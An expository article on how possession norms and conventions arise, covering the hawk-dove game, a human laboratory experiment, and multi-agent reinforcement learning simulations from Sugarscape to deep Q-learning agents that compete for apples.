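# Possession norms and human-compatible conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

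## Possession as a convention and how agents learn one

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents often want more than the environment holds. For example, two agents might reach a food patch that can feed only one. They could fight, which would harm both, or they could divide the food, take turns or trade for it. The latecomer could also leave the patch to the agent already there, even if it could take the patch by force.

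People follow that last rule so routinely that they rarely notice it, as when they leave a train seat empty because a stranger's coat is on it. Many animals follow a similar rule. Since about 2001, researchers have built simulations to test whether artificial agents come to respect possession without being instructed to, and whether they settle on the same conventions as people. The answer depends partly on what designers built into each simulation and what they left the agents to learn, for reasons that follow from the basic logic of the problem.

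### Possession, property, convention and norm

An agent possesses something by having it, standing on it or controlling access to it. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) describes possession as a relation between an individual and an asset, and property as a legal relation between individuals with regard to that asset. A thief, for example, possesses a stolen bicycle that is still someone else's property. A simulated world with no courts or registers starts with only possession, and whether other agents will respect it is an open question.

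David Hume gave the classic account of how people might come to respect each other's possessions without a ruler or a contract. *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, observes that external goods are scarce and easy to carry off. Each person therefore gains by leaving another in possession of his goods, "provided he will act in the same manner with regard to ...". Two men can row a boat in time without promising to, and the rule about possession develops in the same way, gradually, as people repeatedly experience the consequences of breaking it. For Hume, the word "property" is unintelligible until this convention is in place.

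David Lewis made this idea a definition in 1969, and his account is arguably still the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists its conditions, which driving on the right fits well. A regularity in a group is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, everyone ranks the possible outcomes in roughly the same way, everyone prefers general conformity given that nearly all conform, and everyone would have preferred conformity to some rival regularity if nearly all had followed that one. All of this must also be common knowledge, so that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

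Much of that is too demanding for a simulated forager, which has no beliefs about what its neighbours know. Philosophers had already relaxed the requirements for people. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society that believes, on religious grounds, that its language is the only possible one. Burge argued that the language is still conventional, because the arbitrariness lies in the situation and not in what the speakers believe. A working definition in that spirit suits artificial agents better: a convention is a regularity that each agent follows because the others do, where a different regularity would have worked as well or nearly as well.

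Unlike a convention alone, a norm involves a shared classification of conduct as acceptable or not, upheld by sanctions. Sanctions are penalties or marks of disapproval that fall on whoever breaks the norm. Lewis thought conventions tend to become norms, since a person who breaks one acts against their own preferences and everyone else's, and invites reproach. Margaret Gilbert replied that rational agents could in theory keep a convention going without ever treating it as a norm or enforcing it. The distinction matters because "possession norm" covers any rule by which others leave a resource to its current holder even when they could take it, so whether anyone punishes a breach has to be established separately.

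### The hawk-dove game

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) analyses such contests as a game in which two animals meet over a resource of value V. An animal playing hawk escalates until it wins or gets hurt, while one playing dove displays and retreats if the other escalates. When two hawks fight, each wins half the time and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C, so each expects (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource. Two doves settle the contest without injury, and each expects V/2.

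If V = 2 and C = 4, two hawks average −1 each, two doves average 1 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and leaves it 0. Neither an all-hawk nor an all-dove population can last, because a dove among hawks gets 0 where they get −1, and a hawk among doves gets 2 where they get 1. The population is in balance when hawks and doves do equally well. If a share p of opponents play hawk, a hawk expects −p + 2(1 − p) and a dove expects 1 − p, and the two are equal at p = 1/2. (Maynard Smith and Parker's general result is p = V/C.) The food would give everyone an average of 1 if nobody fought, but a quarter of all meetings end in a fight, and the injuries lower the average to 0.5.

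Suppose both agents can now see who was there first. Maynard Smith and Parker call a difference like this an uncorrelated asymmetry if it affects neither the value of the resource to either agent nor the odds in a fight. An agent can still act on it, which gives four simple strategies: always hawk, always dove, hawk as holder and dove as intruder (the bourgeois strategy), and dove as holder and hawk as intruder (anti-bourgeois). *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Kohli and Haslam, 2017) gives the payoffs in general form. The table below shows what each strategy in the left-hand column earns against each opponent when V = 2, C = 4, and each agent is equally likely to be holder or intruder.

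| | Always hawk | Bourgeois | Anti-bourgeois | Always dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hawk | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Bourgeois | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Anti-bourgeois | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always dove | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Two bourgeois agents never fight. Each gets 2 as holder and 0 as intruder, for an average of 1, twice the average in the mixed population. An agent that deviates among bourgeois agents does worse. If it always plays hawk, it gets 2 as holder and −1 as intruder, for an average of 0.5. If it always plays dove, it splits the food as holder and gets nothing as intruder, which also averages 0.5. An anti-bourgeois agent, which plays dove as holder and hawk as intruder, averages 0. The bourgeois strategy is therefore evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare mutant cannot invade, and this is true whenever C > V > 0.

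The same argument holds if the words "holder" and "intruder" are swapped throughout, so a population in which holders always step aside for newcomers also averages 1 and also resists every deviant. Kohli and Haslam confirm the symmetry with replicator dynamics, a model in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. They find the same three rates of return at both equilibria, −V/4, −C/4 and (V − C)/4. With these numbers the rates are −0.5, −1 and −0.5, which match the shortfalls of the three deviants. If only the two conventions are present and a share q of the population is bourgeois, a bourgeois agent averages q and an anti-bourgeois agent 1 − q, so whichever convention has more than half the population takes over.

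Agents from two such populations do badly when they meet. If a bourgeois agent holds the patch and an anti-bourgeois agent intrudes, they fight, for a payoff of −1. When the roles are reversed, neither fights and they split the food, for a payoff of 1. Their average payoff is therefore 0, below the 0.5 averaged by agents with no convention, even though each convention worked perfectly within its own population.

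Using possession to settle a contest is an example of what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, players tie their choices to a shared signal and none of them gains by ignoring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two people who want to dine together but favour different restaurants. Each gets 2 points for dining together at their own favourite, 1 for dining together at the other's and 0 if they miss each other. If they randomise separately, each averages 2/3, but if both follow the same coin toss, each averages 3/2. Possession can replace the coin toss as the shared signal. A holder who expects the intruder to back down gets 2 from hawk and 1 from dove, so it stands firm. An intruder who expects resistance gets 0 from dove and −1 from hawk, so it leaves. However, possession is only as fair as a coin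 toss if everyone is the holder about equally often. Biologists have worried about animals that never get a territory and cannot breed without one, since they have little to lose by fighting.

The possession rule does not meet Lewis's definition of a convention. A bourgeois agent would rather its opponent played dove even when the opponent holds the patch, so it does not prefer that everyone conform. Robert Sugden argued from cases like this that conventions, including property, need not solve coordination problems in Lewis's sense. The looser definition above follows Sugden on that point.

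### Why the mirror image is so rare

The anti-bourgeois rule hardly exists in nature. According to Fabbri and colleagues, *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) surveyed 100 papers and found 84 species with the bourgeois convention and one with its opposite. Kokko and colleagues were cautious about the evidence for pure convention, because experiments often cannot separate an animal's motivation to fight from the outcome of the contest. They also raised a theoretical puzzle, which is that "owner" and "intruder" are labels, and a rule that whoever faces the sun backs down would settle contests just as well.

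The usual explanation is that owners and intruders differ in more than their labels. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real asymmetry is perfectly uncorrelated, since a resident that has explored its territory and built its nest has more to lose. In a related game, a contest of endurance, they showed that when the owner values the resource more, a population that starts out ignoring roles evolves toward letting the owner win, although letting the intruder win would also be stable if it became established. The more recent *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* takes much the same view, that the basic game does not satisfactorily explain the missing equilibrium until the modeller adds some difference between owners and intruders.

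Kokko and colleagues argued against this. In their model, owners breed while homeless "floaters" look for a vacancy or fight for a territory, and the number of floaters and their chances of finding a vacancy depend on how aggressive everyone is. The paradoxical rule was stable wherever full respect for ownership was. But when the population started with everyone fighting, which they think is the most likely ancestral state, it mostly evolved partial or complete respect for ownership. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, by Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues, lets intruders sometimes mistake themselves for owners. These mistakes also favoured the bourgeois rule, but not by enough to explain why the paradoxical rule is so rare.

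A pure convention is also hard to find in the field. The standard example used to be the speckled wood butterfly, whose males hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. *Game theory in biology* describes an experiment in which a researcher netted an owner, waited until another male had moved in, and released the first. The new occupant won every time, as the theory predicts. However, later observers found that an owner who had left for a while typically got the patch back after an aerial contest.

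If the designer of an environment makes a patch more valuable to whoever has been tending it, or gives the occupant the first shot, the game favors the bourgeois outcome before the artificial agents have learned anything.

### A laboratory test with people

Fabbri and colleagues tested whether people use possession as a cue when no law enforces it. They recruited 474 participants, mostly students, and divided them into groups of six. Each group played 30 rounds of hawk-dove, with new random pairs in every round and no communication. Each pair played for 50 tokens, worth one euro. Two hawks lost 25 each, a hawk facing a dove took all 50, and two doves kept 15 each after a charge for sharing. The screen called the choices A and B, and the instructions never mentioned possession or property. If players randomised independently, in equilibrium they would choose hawk seven times in twelve and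 earn an average of 6.25 tokens a round. Pairs that coordinated on one hawk and one dove would average 25 tokens per player.

Before each contest, one player in the pair received either the tokens or only a colour, either by luck or by winning a short competition. The last column of the table compares how often pairs ended up with that player playing hawk and the other playing dove.

| Treatment | What sets one player apart | How they got it | Bourgeois coordination |
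|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | Holds the 50 tokens | Positioned more on-screen sliders in one minute | The benchmark, among the highest |
| Treasure Trove | Holds the 50 tokens | First to find and enter a hidden code | No significant difference from Labor |
| Master Red | Has a colour, holds nothing | The same treasure hunt | No significant difference from Labor |
| Gift | Holds the 50 tokens | Chance | Lower, at marginal significance |
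| Lucky Red | Has a colour, holds nothing | Chance | Significantly lower |

No treatment in which players held tokens produced an anti-bourgeois convention. Holders defended most often when they had worked for the tokens, which Fabbri and colleagues connect with John Locke's view that labour entitles people to property. In theory, the random colours red and blue would have worked well as the basis for a convention, but only one of the fifteen Lucky Red groups settled into a clear pattern in 30 rounds.

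Fabbri and colleagues conclude that possession is a superior coordinating cue, but comparing their treatments suggests that winning mattered at least as much as holding. The winners in Master Red possessed nothing, yet their groups coordinated on letting them have the tokens significantly more than the Gift groups coordinated on letting lucky holders keep theirs. Possession by chance did discourage the reverse pattern, which was significantly more common in Lucky Red than in any other treatment, but the experimenters report no significant difference between Gift and Lucky Red in bourgeois coordination.

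The participants had also grown up surrounded by property. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that possession may be culturally loaded in a way that colour is not, and that their design cannot separate nature from nurture. An agent that starts from random behaviour has no such history, so neither colour nor possession has an initial advantage unless something in the agent's environment makes one easier to see or more useful.

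### From the payoff table to a learning agent

Players in a hawk-dove table know that there is a contest and which role they have, and they choose between two predefined behaviors. Most experiments with learning agents remove some of these simplifications.

The setting is usually a Markov game, in which the actions of several agents change a shared world step by step. If the agents compete for a food patch, the state of the world would include where each agent stands and whether the food has regrown. Each agent receives its own observation of that state, perhaps only the few squares around it, and picks an action such as moving, eating or striking. The current state and all the agents' actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. The game doesn't define a "holder". Possession is a pattern in the game's states, such as an agent having stood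 on the patch for the last five steps, so an agent that observes only the present moment may be unable to tell the holder from a latecomer unless it has a memory.

Reinforcement learning is the process by which an agent improves its policy, the rule that takes it from observations to actions. It tries things and shifts toward those that bring more reward over time. In one standard method, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the long-run value of taking action a after observation o. After each step it applies the update

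Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

where r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent that keeps getting hurt on occupied patches will gradually lower its estimate for stepping onto them.

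An agent can easily learn to keep off an occupied patch if the punishment is immediate. Suppose the agent walks onto the patch, eats, wanders about, and the holder hits it ten steps later. The agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to the blow, a problem called credit assignment. Discounting makes learning harder still, because it reduces the weight of delayed punishment. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an injury of 4 that arrives ten steps later weighs only about 1.4 at the moment of decision. That is less than food worth 2 eaten on the spot, so the agent does better by intruding. With γ = 0.99, the same injury weighs about 3.6 and outweighs the food. A designer's choice of γ can therefore determine whether agents learn to keep off occupied patches, even though γ has nothing to do with property.

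Independent learners each run such a process alone and treat the other agents as part of the environment, even though those agents are learning too. An agent may discover that holders run away when challenged, but by the time it challenges them regularly, they have learned to fight. Convergence is not guaranteed in general, and simulated populations of even very simple agents find the bourgeois rule only some of the time.

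In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself or with partners that are learning alongside it. Their habits develop together, so they can readily reach a convention, but their success doesn't show whether others use the same one. Cross-play tests this by pairing agents from separate training runs. With the hawk-dove numbers, agents from a run that ended bourgeois and agents from one that ended anti-bourgeois each score 1 in self-play, but 0 when paired with each other. If runs were equally likely to end either way, agents drawn from two different runs would average 0.5, no better than the population with no convention. Trained agents do fail in this way, including in much more complex games.

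### Four checks on a claim of possession

When an experimenter reports that agents have come to respect possession, the first thing to check is whether behaviour is regular within each group. Fabbri and colleagues calculated in advance what their pooled data would look like. If nobody used the cue, holders playing hawk and intruders playing hawk would each make up 7/24 of all choices. If every group followed a convention perfectly, but half followed the opposite one from the rest, each would make up 1/4. The two cases would look almost the same on a graph of averages.

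Intruders that yield to holders may only be yielding to whoever is stronger, closer to the food, or better placed to strike. As in the butterfly experiment, researchers can test this by changing who holds the patch, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether intruders now defer to the new holder. If they still defer to the old one, they are responding to something about that individual rather than to possession.

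A rule is a convention only if a different rule could also have worked. Repeating the training from different random starting points gives a rough test of this. If holders win in some runs and newcomers win in others, the rule was arbitrary in Lewis's sense. If every run ends the same way, something in the rewards or the physics probably favoured that outcome. The behaviour may be just as useful, but it is then closer to a forced choice than to a convention, and it is weak evidence of what agents would do if the rewards and physics didn't favour it.

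The final question is whether anyone other than the holder enforces the rule. In hawk-dove, the holder defends its own patch and there are no bystanders. Fabbri and colleagues' participants also had nobody to appeal to. A full norm requires third parties who sanction an intruder at some loss to themselves, even though they would not have got the food anyway. When such punishment appears in a simulation, it matters a lot whether the agents discovered it or the designer rewarded them for it.

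## Possession rules in simple simulated populations, 2001–2018

The agents in early simulations of possession were very simple. Many followed fixed rules all their lives, and the others learned only how often to fight or yield and, in some cases, whom to meet. This makes it fairly easy to trace why a possession rule spread or died out.

### Possession claims in Sugarscape

Flentge, Polani and Uthmann (2001), in *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes*, studied a population in which bystanders could punish theft. They used Sugarscape, Epstein and Axtell's 1996 simulated world. In this version, each cell of a 50-by-50 grid grows one unit of sugar per step, up to a limit that varies by cell. Each agent moves to the richest free cell it can see, takes all the sugar there and burns a fixed amount per step. Agents die of hunger or old age, and they can have children only if they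 have at least as much sugar as they had at birth.

Flentge and colleagues let agents mark cells that nobody else had marked. A mark lasted until its maker died, even if the maker was far away, so marking a cell was a claim rather than physical possession. Whether others respected the mark depended on two on/off switches called "memes", Richard Dawkins's word for pieces of culture that people copy from one another. An agent with the possession meme marked cells and never took sugar from a cell that another agent had marked. If it also had the sanction meme, it removed sugar from any agent it saw taking from someone else's marked cell. Children got their memes from their parents. In most experiments, agents also overwrote their neighbours' memes at random, whether or not the memes had done them any good.

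The experimenters ran each setting 100 times for 2,000 steps, starting with 400 agents. When nobody had the possession meme, populations survived only if agents burned two units of sugar per step, the lowest rate tested. When everyone had it, populations often survived at higher burn rates too. The benefit came from leaving sugar to grow, not from avoiding fights, since agents in this world do not fight. An agent that burned two units per step could live by walking back and forth between two cells it owned, while agents without the norm collected less on average and often had too little sugar to reproduce. The norm also wasted sugar, because cells stopped growing once they were full and owners lost track of cells they could not see. At the lowest burn rate, the land supported about 150 fewer agents with the norm than without it.

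Although the norm helped the population, it did not spread by itself. When half the agents started with the possession meme and there was no punishment, the meme took over in only two runs and vanished in all the others. Agents without it could eat anywhere, so they had more children. In one run, the share of agents with the meme fell from half to below a fifth while the population grew to about 600. The meme then disappeared, and the population later died out.

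Flentge and colleagues describe an earlier series of simulations with the same problem. Conte and Castelfranchi found in 1995 that a rule against attacking agents who were eating their own food produced the least aggression and the strongest agents, provided everyone followed it. When only half the population did, the rule-followers became the weakest. Once neighbours could tell each other who the cheaters were, the rule-followers became nearly as strong as the cheaters.

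In Sugarscape, the norm took hold much more often when every agent that respected marks also punished theft with a fine of four units, as long as punishing took nothing from the punisher. It took hold most often when agents could see far, because more witnesses then fined each thief. If only half of the agents that respected marks punished at the start, the fine had to be about twice as large to have the same effect.

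Flentge and colleagues then made punishers lose four units each time they imposed a fine of twelve. Agents that respected marks but left punishment to others now had an advantage. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem. In the run they describe in detail, the sanction meme declined from the beginning. The possession meme spread at first, then declined once too few punishers remained.

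The way memes spread mattered less. In one variant, the poorer of two neighbours copied the richer, which made the norm disappear faster when there was no punishment and take hold faster when punishers lost nothing by punishing. Random copying slowed both processes. It helped the norm a little when punishing left punishers worse off, apparently because it slowed the decline in their numbers.

Flentge and colleagues wrote respect for claims and the practice of punishing theft into the simulation, rather than leaving the agents to invent them, and tested whether both would last. They name the lack of learning within an agent's lifetime as a problem with their model.

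### From possession to trade

In Sugarscape, the owner of a marked cell does not resist an agent that robs it, so respect for claims depends on outsiders. In the hawk-dove game, the holder fights back, which alone can make yielding worthwhile. In *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (2002), Yee used the hawk-dove game to ask whether the bourgeois strategy survives when property is scarce and whether trade could develop from it. Yee compared payoffs mathematically and did not simulate a population.

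Suppose there are n plots of land for N agents, each agent holds at most one, and every agent tries to intrude on all the others' plots. In a large population, an average agent is the holder in a fraction f = g/(1 + g) of its contests, where g = n/N. With one plot for every four agents, f is 0.2. In a bourgeois population, an agent wins a plot of value V when it is the holder and nothing when it is the intruder, so it averages fV per contest. An agent that also fights as an intruder still wins V as the holder, but in the other 1 − f of its contests it averages V/2 − h, where h is the average harm a fight does to each side. It therefore does worse whenever h is greater than V/2, however scarce land is. The calculation assumes that everyone has an equal chance of holding land, so it leaves out agents that never get a plot.

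Yee then let one side value the plot at V and the other at a smaller amount v. A "trader" behaves like a bourgeois agent toward everyone except other traders. When two traders meet and the intruder values the plot more, the intruder buys it at a price between v and V. If V = 3 and v = 1, and each agent is equally likely to be holder or intruder, bourgeois agents average 1, because half the time the plot stays with the agent that values it less. Traders average 1.5, because the plot always ends up with the agent that values it more. The price does not affect this average.

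If a fight costs each side more than (V + v)/4, trading is the only stable pure strategy. At somewhat lower costs, both trading and fighting are stable, and whichever becomes established first persists. At still lower costs, only fighting is stable. However, Yee's agents already know what they and others would pay, and they can carry out a sale. Yee suggests that animals rarely trade because they have no money and cannot keep track of debts among strangers.

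### The missing mirror image

Yee calls possession the unique stable strategy, but only because the list of competing strategies leaves out its mirror image, the anti-bourgeois rule. Yee acknowledges that this rule is stable too, and attributes its rarity to the burden of moving, since agents that follow it repeatedly give up one place and have to take another. The social spider *Oecobius civitas* lives roughly this way. A spider driven from its web may run into a neighbour's, and the neighbour then leaves for another web, so one displaced spider can set off a chain of moves.

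The burden of moving is one possible explanation, and confusion about who the owner is may be another. Yee recounts an unpublished experiment by Larry Gilbert on swallowtail butterflies, whose males hold hilltops where females come to mate. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in a dark room on its off days. After a couple of weeks, each male chased away all visitors, which left with little resistance. Gilbert then released both males there on the same day, and they fought for many minutes and seriously injured each other. He took this as evidence that swallowtails defer to whoever was there first, though a virus killed the colony before the study was finished.

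In *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt model intruders that can mistake themselves for owners. Animals search for sites over many periods, and each animal is either an owner or a non-owner, and either injured or uninjured. An animal gets 1 if it ends the contest as an uninjured owner, less if it ends as an injured owner, and nothing if it ends without a site. An intruder believes it is the owner with probability θ, so it attacks with probability θu₁ + (1 − θ)u₂, where u₁ is its probability of attacking when it believes it is the owner and u₂ is its probability of attacking when it believes it is the intruder.

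If intruders mistake themselves for owners 20% of the time (θ = 0.2), a bourgeois intruder attacks 20% of the time. An anti-bourgeois intruder attacks 80% of the time, because it holds back when it thinks it is the owner. An owner that stands its ground against anti-bourgeois intruders will therefore sometimes keep its site without a fight. Previously, bourgeois behaviour could evolve in this repeated game only if owners were naturally more likely to win fights. Mistakes about ownership make it easier for this behaviour to evolve. The model ignores what an owner loses by abandoning a site, so Yee's explanation could still account for what confusion does not explain.

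### Learning what a signal means

In all these models, a strategy succeeds by leaving more copies of itself. De Beule (2012), in *Overcoming the Tragedy of the Commune in the Hawk-Dove game*, asked how agents could instead learn a rule during their lives. The "tragedy" in the title is that hawks can invade a population of peaceful doves. De Beule pointed out that genes cannot encode the meaning of a sign that reads "private property", so each generation has to learn it.

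Before each contest, De Beule's "coding" agents receive one of two signals, "first" or "second", and choose hawk or dove. They use a simple method called Roth-Erev learning. Each agent keeps a score for each action under each signal, and chooses actions in proportion to their scores for the signal it received. After the contest, the agent shrinks both of those scores by a factor λ and adds the payoff to the score of the action it took. Scores for the other signal stay the same.

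Suppose λ is 0.95 and all scores start at 10. An agent sees "first", plays hawk against a dove and earns 2.5. Its hawk score for "first" becomes 9.5 + 2.5 = 12, while its dove score falls to 9.5. Its chance of playing hawk the next time it sees "first" is now about 56%, up from 50%. Meanwhile, its opponents learn that playing dove works better against it when they see "second". Small accidental preferences can grow this way until the whole population shares a rule. That rule can be bourgeois or anti-bourgeois (De Beule calls the latter "anarchist"), since the payoffs favour neither. The signal could also be something unrelated to possession, such as a colour.

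Groups of coding agents did not always reach a shared rule. Agents explored less as they gained experience, and different agents could become fixed in different habits. When De Beule replaced randomly chosen agents with inexperienced ones, the newcomers kept exploring and tended to pick up whichever rule was already spreading. With suitable learning settings, the population then settled on one of the two conventions.

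De Beule also had 100 agents, a mix of coders, hawks and doves, compete to reproduce. Each agent played an average of 10 to 80 contests between one replacement and the next. When coders had enough time to learn, they took over almost as reliably as agents born with the bourgeois rule. When they settled on habits too quickly, they lost their advantage and took over only about as often as expected by chance.

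Conventions can form without population turnover, although De Beule concludes that they cannot. In De Beule's own simulations, fixed groups failed to form a convention only some of the time, and later work produced conventions in populations whose members never changed.

### When agents choose whom to meet

In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018), agents also use Roth-Erev learning, but each round every agent picks another to visit, and the two play hawk-dove. Each agent keeps separate sets of scores for how to act as host, how to act as visitor and whom to visit. Visitors learn which hosts are worth visiting, but hosts cannot control who comes. The bourgeois rule here is to play hawk at home and dove when visiting, and the host-guest rule is the reverse.

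Foley and colleagues ran the simulations for a million rounds with populations of 20 to 2,000 agents. In nearly every run, the agents ended up close to one of the two conventions or to an arrangement built around a few popular hosts. The outcome depended mainly on how the agents found partners.

| Condition | Usual outcome |
|---|---|
| Random visits, same payoffs for hosts and visitors | An even split between bourgeois and anti-bourgeois |
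| Random visits, payoffs favouring one rule | The favoured rule more often, in proportion to the bias |
| Learned visits, occasional random choices, same payoffs | Anti-bourgeois in most runs |
| Learned visits, payoffs very strongly favouring the bourgeois rule | Bourgeois more often than anti-bourgeois |
| Learned visits, no random choices | Usually a mixture, with a few anti-bourgeois hosts and many visitors that always play hawk |
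| Host and visitor both adjust their tie after a meeting | Usually one host that always plays dove, visited by hawks |

Northeastern University's *The evolution of conflict resolution* quotes Christoph Riedl, one of the modellers, as saying that the host-guest rule made up the "vast majority" of final states and that the ownership rule was "quite rare". The host-guest rule was even more common when agents started with random preferences, and less common when they learned more slowly whom to visit.

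The bias begins when one host happens to play dove a little more often than others. Visitors do well there, so they come back more often and learn to play hawk when they visit. Because its visitors now mostly play hawk, the host learns that dove works better at home. Eventually two such hosts find each other, and each learns to play hawk when visiting the other. They then follow the full anti-bourgeois rule, and the rest of the population soon learns it too. Occasional random choices help these popular hosts find each other. An aggressive host does not start this process, because visitors learn to go elsewhere.

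Another hawk-dove model, *Avoiding the bullies*, gave higher-ranking agents an extra reward in fights. When agents met at random, conventions survived considerable inequality but broke down into pure hawks and doves as inequality increased further. When agents could choose their partners, they isolated the bullies, and the convention survived at every level of inequality tested.

Foley and colleagues conclude that territorial behaviour is probably common because territory is valuable in itself, rather than because respecting it helps avoid fights. Their model supports this only for low-stakes contests, since a host that yields loses one payoff but keeps its home, and there is always another host to visit. Riedl's own example, a host and a guest who both want the last appetizer, fits the model much better than a dispute over the house. *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022) states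 that ownership can be a true convention when stakes are low but rarely evolves then, and that when stakes are high it evolves readily but is no longer arbitrary enough to count as a convention.

### What the agents did not have to learn

All of these models give the agent knowledge of who has the prior claim, or at least a belief about it. In Sugarscape a visible mark shows the claim, and in the learning models a signal or the role of host does. Supplying this information solves a large part of the problem in advance. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) left ownership out of a repeated contest, and in most situations the stable outcome was for one animal to dominate the other.

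The agents in these models also choose from predefined responses. A De Beule or Foley agent picks "hawk" or "dove", so it does not have to learn that standing in a doorway keeps others out, or that a threat works only if the other agent notices it. In Sugarscape, a single switch makes an agent both claim land and respect others' claims, so no agent can do one without the other. An agent given only raw observations and basic movements would have to learn how to take and defend things before it could follow either rule.

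## Territory, exchange and theft among deep reinforcement learners, 2017–2023

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to choose basic movements directly from what the agent sees, so the designer does not have to define actions such as "play hawk" or "mark this cell". *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to study twelve agents in a field of apples. Each agent could walk, turn and fire a beam that temporarily disabled a rival. The rules included nothing about territory or ownership, and the agents began by moving at random.

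### A field of apples

Economists call a fishery or a pasture a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people out and what one person takes is no longer available to others. The apple field has the same two properties. Apples grow back only within two squares of other apples. The chance per step that an apple appears on an empty growing spot is 1% with one or two apples in that range, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more.

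A spot in a full cluster gets a new apple after about 10 steps on average, while a spot with only one or two apples nearby takes about 100. If an agent picks the last apples in an isolated cluster, none grow back there until the field resets at the end of the episode, which lasts about 1,000 steps. A lone forager gains by leaving some apples, since it will pick whatever grows back. Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small map, and it learned to harvest sustainably. With twelve foragers, most of what one agent leaves goes to the others.

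The beam is five squares wide and removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. It does not change scores directly, but an agent that is hit cannot pick apples while it is out, and the agent that fires loses a little time chasing and aiming. In earlier experiments with people, participants could pay a fee to fine each other. Perolat and colleagues considered the beam more realistic because it acts inside the game and not just on the scores.

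The agents are independent learners that use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values because there are too many possible views to list in a table. Each agent has a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units, uses a discount factor of 0.99, and is rewarded only for its own apples. The agents act entirely at random at first, and still do so one time in ten by the end of training.

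The design limits what the agents can learn about possession. Each agent sees the field as coloured pixels, in a window that reaches 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It appears blue in its own view and all the others appear red, so it cannot tell one rival from another. It also chooses each action from the current view alone, so it cannot tell a long-standing holder from a newcomer.

### Collapse, and recovery through conflict

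An agent's own score is a poor guide to how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues also calculated four measures for the whole group.

| Measure | What it measures | Example with 12 agents and 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples the group collects per step | 3 if the group collects 3,000 apples |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' totals | 1 if all collect the same; about 0.08 if one agent collects everything |
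| Sustainability | The average step at which agents collect their apples | 500 for a steady harvest; 100 if they strip the field at a steady pace by step 200 |
| Peace | The average number of agents in play | 12 if nobody gets hit; 9 if three are always out |

The Gini coefficient adds up the differences between every pair of agents' totals. If there are N agents and agent i collects Rᵢ apples, the coefficient is Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

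For about the first 900 training episodes, apples were plentiful. The agents found no benefit in firing and soon stopped, so peace rose. They also learned to head for the densest clusters, and from about episode 900 they harvested so fast that the apples had no time to grow back. At the worst point, they stripped the field by about step 500 of each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

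The recovery began around episode 1,500, when agents learned that hitting a rival while apples were scarce left more for themselves. They then learned to fire when apples were less scarce, and later when there were plenty. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

Perolat and colleagues explain this by the number of agents harvesting at any one time. If three of the twelve are always out, only nine are picking apples, and one hit about every eight steps is enough to maintain this. In a comparison run without the beam, agents frequently exhausted the field before the end of the episode. With the beam, they kept the apples from running out by repeatedly knocking each other out of the field. The designers had not planned this solution, but it involved no agreement to hold back and no respect for anyone's patch.

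### One armed agent, and maps with walls

Perolat and colleagues had to give an agent an advantage to get it to hold a territory on the open map. They trained twelve agents again but let only one fire. The armed agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map. Across repeated runs, the armed agent moved around less than the unarmed ones and collected more apples. It generally kept apples growing inside its territory, while the other eleven stripped the rest of the map. Economists would expect this, because an agent with exclusive use of a territory bears the whole loss from overharvesting it.

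Walls could also provide an advantage. Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents the beam again and divided the field into four regions. On one map, each region had a single entrance, which one agent could guard. A second map was the same except that apples grew closer together, and therefore faster, in one region. A third had three entrances to each region, and a fourth had no interior walls. The agents' apple totals were much more unequal on the two maps with single entrances. There, the first agent to learn how to shut others out took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region was richer. On the other two maps, an early lead did not last.

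### Why nobody disarms

To study whether the agents would have done better without the beam, Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, which the economist Thomas Schelling devised for games with many players and two options. Here, each player follows either a policy that fires the beam or one that does not. The horizontal axis shows the number of players that do not fire, and three curves show the average scores of the players that fire, the players that do not, and all players. The researchers estimated the curves by running trained policies together in different proportions.

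After 3,000 episodes, an agent scored more by firing than by not firing, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to fire. However, the group collected the most apples when seven players did not fire and the rest did. Any of those seven could have gained by starting to fire.

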